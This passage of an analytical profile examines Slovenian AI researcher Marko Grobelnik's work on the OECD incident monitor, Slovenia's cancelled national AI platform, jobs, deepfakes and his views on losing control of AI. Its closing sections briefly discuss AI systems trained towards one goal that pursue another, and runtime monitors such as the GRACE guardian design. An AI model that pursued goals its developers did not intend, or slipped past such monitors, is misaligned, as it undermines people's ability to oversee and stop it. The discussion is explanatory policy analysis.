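In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) tested the monitor on a policy question, how AI harms workers in the United States. The search returned 600 incidents from January 2023 to August 2024, with 6,744 news reports. Ledford found it hard to identify labour problems in them. The only relevant label, "workers", covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and the engineers who build it. Incidents involving workers clustered in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. An algorithm cutting a warehouse worker's shifts is much less likely to make the news. In arts and entertainment, 70% of the incidents involving workers were future threats.

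The OECD has not answered Ledford directly, but it concedes that news reports probably capture only a subset of incidents. It calls them a useful starting point and states that it does not independently verify them. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission process. These additions would help with Ledford's problem, since a worker could report a harm that no journalist had covered. Grobelnik and colleagues promised open submissions in October 2024, but the OECD still describes the process as under development.

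According to The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy's *Learning from AI incidents*, a blog post about an OECD conference in December 2024, Grobelnik acknowledged that the monitor could miss smaller incidents and those not reported in English, and that it covered only civilian uses of AI.

### Ties to the data suppliers

Most of the Observatory's data belongs to companies, which can change their terms or stop supplying it. Microsoft owns two of the suppliers, LinkedIn and GitHub. The Observatory also uses OpenAI's models to help classify news stories as incidents, including stories about OpenAI. There is no evidence that this has biased the results, but the OECD could check by having people, or another company's model, label a sample.

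The closest tie is between Grobelnik's laboratory and Event Registry, which supplies the news for both the media charts and the incident monitor. Leban, the company's chief executive, describes it in the presentation *Event Registry* as a spin-off from the laboratory that started in 2017 with Google funding. A 2018 company page, *Our Story*, lists Grobelnik as co-founder and president, but it is too old to show whether he still holds the post or owns shares.

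The laboratory had good technical reasons to use a system its own researchers had developed. But it is also a partner in a public project that relies on Event Registry, a company its co-leader helped to found, and the OECD's partners page lists the company beside Microsoft and LinkedIn without mentioning the connection. Disclosing the connection there would let readers take it into account, especially when they ask why the monitor began with news reports instead of court records or complaints to regulators.

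## Jobs, access to AI and the risk of losing control

In November 2025 the Slovenian government set out to give everyone in the country free access to leading AI tools, and Grobelnik publicly supported the plan. A new government stopped it nine months later. This is the best-documented case of Grobelnik backing a specific public spending plan on AI.

### The national AI platform

Robert Golob, then prime minister, announced the tender on 12 November at a technology park near the Italian border. According to GOV.SI's *We want every Slovenian to have free access to artificial intelligence tools*, the platform was for individuals, companies, public employees and researchers. Golob promised that only users would have access to their data and that providers could not train models on it. His government was talking to some of the world's largest providers and expected to reach an agreement with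 one of them within months.

According to Ara's *Free and publicly available artificial intelligence* (2025), the state would make agreements with providers and, in parallel, build infrastructure for models of its own. It did not plan to train its own model from scratch. It set aside €10 million a year and aimed to start in the first half of 2026.

Grobelnik explained why he supported the platform in an interview with the news site Siol.net, under a headline that called access to the best AI tools a strategic question. According to his laboratory's summary, Jožef Stefan Institute's *Strategic Access to AI* (2025), his reason was that the United States and China dominate AI. The platform would offer people premium models instead of free, less reliable ones, and lower the barriers for start-ups and for researchers in every field, including the humanities. He also discussed it on *Ob osmih*,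 a podcast of the public broadcaster. Jožef Stefan Institute's *Slovenia to Launch National AI Platform*, which summarizes that conversation, mentions support for technology in the Slovenian language, but does not make clear whether this was his argument or the government's.

His case depends on the difference between free and paid models, because most young Slovenians already use AI. According to Ara, 88% of children aged 12 to 15 and 92% of secondary school students use it. Paid models are better, but a subscription is a small expense for a start-up that has to pay programmers. The platform would probably have been more useful to students and researchers without a budget than to companies.

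The budget was also small for what Golob promised. €10 million a year is €5 for each of two million people. If a premium subscription costs €20 a month, the budget would cover about 42,000 people, or 2% of the population. The government would have needed a very large discount, strict limits on use, or a platform that few people used. The summaries of Grobelnik's interviews don't mention the cost.

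Dozens of experts and organisations objected in an open letter to Golob. They wrote that the plan "endangers security" and conflicts with Slovenian and European strategy. They wanted the money to go to a public, open-source national AI, and they doubted that the government could keep its promise on data. Others saw the announcement as an election ploy. Blaž Abe, a Slovenian economics journalist, told Ara that the country's technology companies didn't understand why the state had favoured large American firms over European ones.

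The objection about dependence is the hardest for Grobelnik to answer. If access to AI is strategic because two countries dominate it, a contract with a company from one of them leaves Slovenia exposed to that company's prices and that country's politics. An argument he has made since could serve as a partial reply. At a business event in October 2026, he divided the AI industry into eleven layers: rare earths, energy, graphics chips, data centres, data, algorithms, models, the environment around the models, agents, applications and physical AI such as robots. He said applications are where companies add value and make money (Jožef Stefan Institute's *Architecture*). A country that makes its money from applications can rent the models they run on, as long as it can change supplier. Golob promised to stay "technologically neutral", but he also expected to sign with a single provider.

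As a middle course, Slovenia could have run a freely downloadable model on its own computers for most users and bought premium access for the people who needed it. That would have kept more of the data in the country but lowered quality somewhat.

Ara quotes an expert who defended the platform on national radio by saying that using free tools was like turning up to a race in an average city car. Ara attributes the remark to "Jozef Stefan", the nineteenth-century physicist the institute is named after, so the real speaker is unknown and the remark should not be attributed to Grobelnik.

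Golob's government left office in 2026. In August the new education and science minister, Borut Rončević, stopped the tender, whose official title described it as access to a platform with top language models. Žurnal24's *Minister ustavil razpis* reported that his ministry expected to run out of money by the end of the year, with a shortfall of about €133 million, and that he put the platform's €10 million towards it. That covers less than 8% of the shortfall. Rončević said that legal obligations had to come first and that the decision did not mean turning away from AI. He gave no opinion on security or dependence on foreign companies, so the dispute between Grobelnik and the letter's signatories was never settled.

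The government that cancelled the project appointed Grobelnik to a new 48-member advisory body, the Strategic Council for AI and digitalisation, on 12 November 2026, exactly a year after Golob's announcement (Reporter's *To je ekipa, ki bo Janši svetovala o umetni inteligenci in digitalizaciji*). The council aims to make Slovenia one of Europe's five most digitally advanced countries by 2031. It has six working groups, on digital government, digital health, schools, cybersecurity, AI in the economy and the business environment, and promises its first measures by early March 2027. According to Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026), one of its main ideas is a mobile app through which people can deal with public offices. That report doesn't mention free access to AI models.

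### Work without earnings

In 2026 Grobelnik was one of four experts who described what Slovenia might be like in 2061. He warned that "work is decoupling from earnings" and said that redefining how people make a living will be a massive challenge as AI and robots take over traditional jobs (Jožef Stefan Institute).

The phrase could describe a future in which companies produce more while paying less in wages, and people who work for a living become poorer. It could also describe one in which people receive an income whether or not they have a job. Grobelnik seems to expect the first unless society arranges the second, but the summary is too short to be sure.

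It contains no remedy either, such as a basic income paid by the state to everyone, or citizens owning shares in the companies that own the machines. A basic income would depend on each new government's willingness to keep paying it. An election and a budget shortfall were enough to end the AI platform, which was a tiny programme by comparison.

In the Siol.net interview, Grobelnik wanted the education system and the labour market to adapt to the growth of AI, and he urged people to start using the tools early. This advice makes sense while AI is changing what workers do. It would help much less in the world he forecasts for 2061, since retraining is useful only if there are jobs to retrain for.

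At the October event, Grobelnik's colleague Blaž Kažič described an AI system their institute had built for Slovenian Sovereign Holding, which manages the state's stakes in companies. It cut the time staff need to prepare a report from a day to a few hours or minutes. Every figure must come with a source, and Kažič said that verifying text takes more work than generating it (Jožef Stefan Institute). The example doesn't show whether the holding will use the time saved to produce more reports or eventually employ fewer people, but the work of checking is a reason to keep at least some of the staff.

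The data from Grobelnik's work with the OECD can't show whether his forecast is right either. The finding that AI jobs make up less than 1% of online vacancies measures demand for AI specialists, so it doesn't capture, for example, an accountant's job disappearing. A better test would be the share of national income that goes to wages. If that share fell for years while output grew, his forecast would look much stronger long before 2061, although economists would still have to rule out other causes, such as weaker unions.

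He has made one prediction with a much earlier date. In *Krasni novi um* ("Brave New Mind"), a television series that began in September 2026, he predicted that humanoid robots would be common in public by about 2031, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute. Even if he is right, those robots may not be able to do a cleaner's or a builder's job for less money than a person would.

### Deepfakes and the race between the United States and China

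Grobelnik told Siol.net that AI poses unprecedented threats to democracy through deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and advanced information attacks. "Unprecedented" is fair if he means the cost and quantity of fakes. Governments forged photographs long before computers, but they needed skilled people and couldn't produce a different forgery for every voter.

The summary doesn't give an example or a countermeasure. It also doesn't address a problem with the platform he supported in the same interview, which would give free premium tools to everyone, including people who want to make deepfakes. Companies can catch some misuse by looking at what their customers do, but Golob had promised that providers would have no access to users' data. The state would have had to weaken that promise, do the monitoring itself or accept more misuse. A plan for universal access has to settle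 this, but the objection isn't decisive, because determined propagandists can pay for their own subscriptions or use models that nobody monitors.

He describes the competition between the United States and China mainly in terms of who has the means to build AI. He told Bloomberg Adria that China's chip industry still lacks many of the components and tools it would need to be independent and to compete with the United States on equal terms. Commenting on Nvidia's H200 chip, he said that the fastest hardware is not enough and that the advantage goes to those who master the data and software that run on it (Jožef Stefan Institute).

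In the same period he called the current phase of AI a "wild west" in which technology outpaces the law. This is an exaggeration for Europe, which already has the AI Act, but it fits the international situation better, because no authority can tell both American and Chinese companies to slow down. His remarks on geopolitics also bear on the problem of control, since a race between the two countries makes it harder for either government to accept a limit that the other might ignore.

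### Are computers four times faster every year?

Much of Grobelnik's urgency comes from exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. His Oslo slides show computer speed growing fourfold each year, which is too fast to come from chips alone. Jensen Huang says chips improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year at best.

Fourfold growth is more plausible for training compute, the total amount of calculation used to make a model, because it depends on the number of chips and how long they run as well as on their speed. If chips become 1.6 times faster in a year, a company can quadruple its training compute by also using 2.5 times as many chip-hours (1.6 × 2.5 = 4). Repeating this for five years would take almost 100 times as many chip-hours as at the start. The company would have to pay for the chips, house them and find the electricity, so this growth can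 slow even if chips keep improving.

Huang's millionfold gain, which Grobelnik quotes in support, is in a third quantity, the speed of processing language models, and it includes improvements in software. None of the three quantities measures how capable a model is. A model trained with four times the computation is usually better, but there is no reason to expect it to be four times as useful.

By October 2026 Grobelnik was putting the claim more cautiously, saying that AI's exponential growth would continue as long as at least some key parameters kept growing exponentially. This is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to test unless he says which parameters he means.

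On the slides, he lists the speed at which AI systems react among the properties that could endanger human rights, and he puts the fourfold growth under that heading. His argument about human oversight doesn't depend on the exact figure, because software can already act faster than a person can follow and would still do so if chips stopped improving.

### Whether people could lose control

In the autumn of 2026, leaders and former employees of large technology companies warned that AI models were slipping out of control and that development should slow down. The newspaper Delo asked Grobelnik and Ivan Bratko, another Slovenian AI expert and now a fellow member of the Strategic Council, how real the danger was. The laboratory's summary includes the question but not their answers (Jožef Stefan Institute), so it doesn't show whether either man shares the alarm.

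According to a summary of a panel at the Draga study days in Opčine, near Trieste, Grobelnik said that the real break had come only in the previous three years, when AI moved out of the background of digital services and became a tool anyone could use directly. He compared it to a magic wand that grants any number of wishes but has no ethics of its own. He said that people used to teach computers, whereas AI systems now improve and learn on their own. The summary concludes that it is therefore crucial who uses AI, for what purpose and under which rules. Its title includes the words "existential risk", but it doesn't attribute them to him.

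The wand is a good image for misuse. It obeys whoever holds it, so the danger comes from that person's wishes, and rules about who may hold it are a sensible response. The image fits a system that learns on its own less well, because its developers may train it towards one goal and get another. It could then do harm even when its user is careful and well-meaning, and restricting who can use it wouldn't fix that. Grobelnik knows about this problem, since his slides mention a mismatch between human and machine values, but the conclusion in the summary covers only misuse.

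He spoke about safety more directly in Paris, at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, from 24 to 26 February 2026. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, the German research centre DFKI reported in *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference*, Grobelnik spoke about real-time monitoring and the strategic risks of generative AI, while the conference itself called for "red lines" (limits that no developer or user may cross).

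"Real-time monitoring" might refer to the kind of work he does for the OECD, where software collects news reports about AI. Governments can learn from these reports, but only after harm has happened and a journalist has written about it. The term might also refer to watching an AI system while it runs. DFKI's researchers presented a design of this second kind, called GRACE, in Paris. One module determines which actions are permissible, using rules it learns from a human instructor. Another lets the AI agent choose the best practical step within those limits, and a "guardian" checks that it complies. Only this second kind of monitoring could help people stop a system in time. It would also need something like red lines to define what should be stopped.

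The podcast AIDEA devoted an episode to Grobelnik's views on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The Jožef Stefan Institute's summary, *The Global AI Race*, mentions the theme but doesn't include anything he said about it.

The best first-hand evidence is older. In January 2025, Grobelnik listed challenges for the near and medium term, including large networks of AI agents "with autonomous emergent behaviors", meaning behaviour that arises from the agents' interaction without anyone designing it. The list also included the question of why language models work at all. He also expected future AI to discover things people don't yet know, using internal representations that people can't interpret. He presented this as an opportunity to reach insights far beyond present knowledge, and it may be one. But an engineer who understands neither the subject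 nor the system's reasoning has little to check its answer against. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but people may have to trust a plan for running a power grid or test it on the grid.

These entries show that he took some elements of loss of control seriously almost two years before the Delo article, but not how likely he thought it was or whether he wanted development to slow down.

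In the summaries of his recent talks and interviews, Grobelnik doesn't rank loss of control against present harms. He talked about deepfakes and jobs when Slovene journalists asked him about Slovenia, and about agents and opaque models when he spoke on the future of the technology, so the emphasis may reflect the occasion more than his priorities. His remarks at Draga come closest to a general position. There he treated the danger as a question of who uses AI, for what purpose and under what rules. That position can cover loss of control if the rules also apply to the systems themselves. The OECD Principles have included such a rule since 2024, on overriding or shutting down harmful systems, but the summaries don't mention it.
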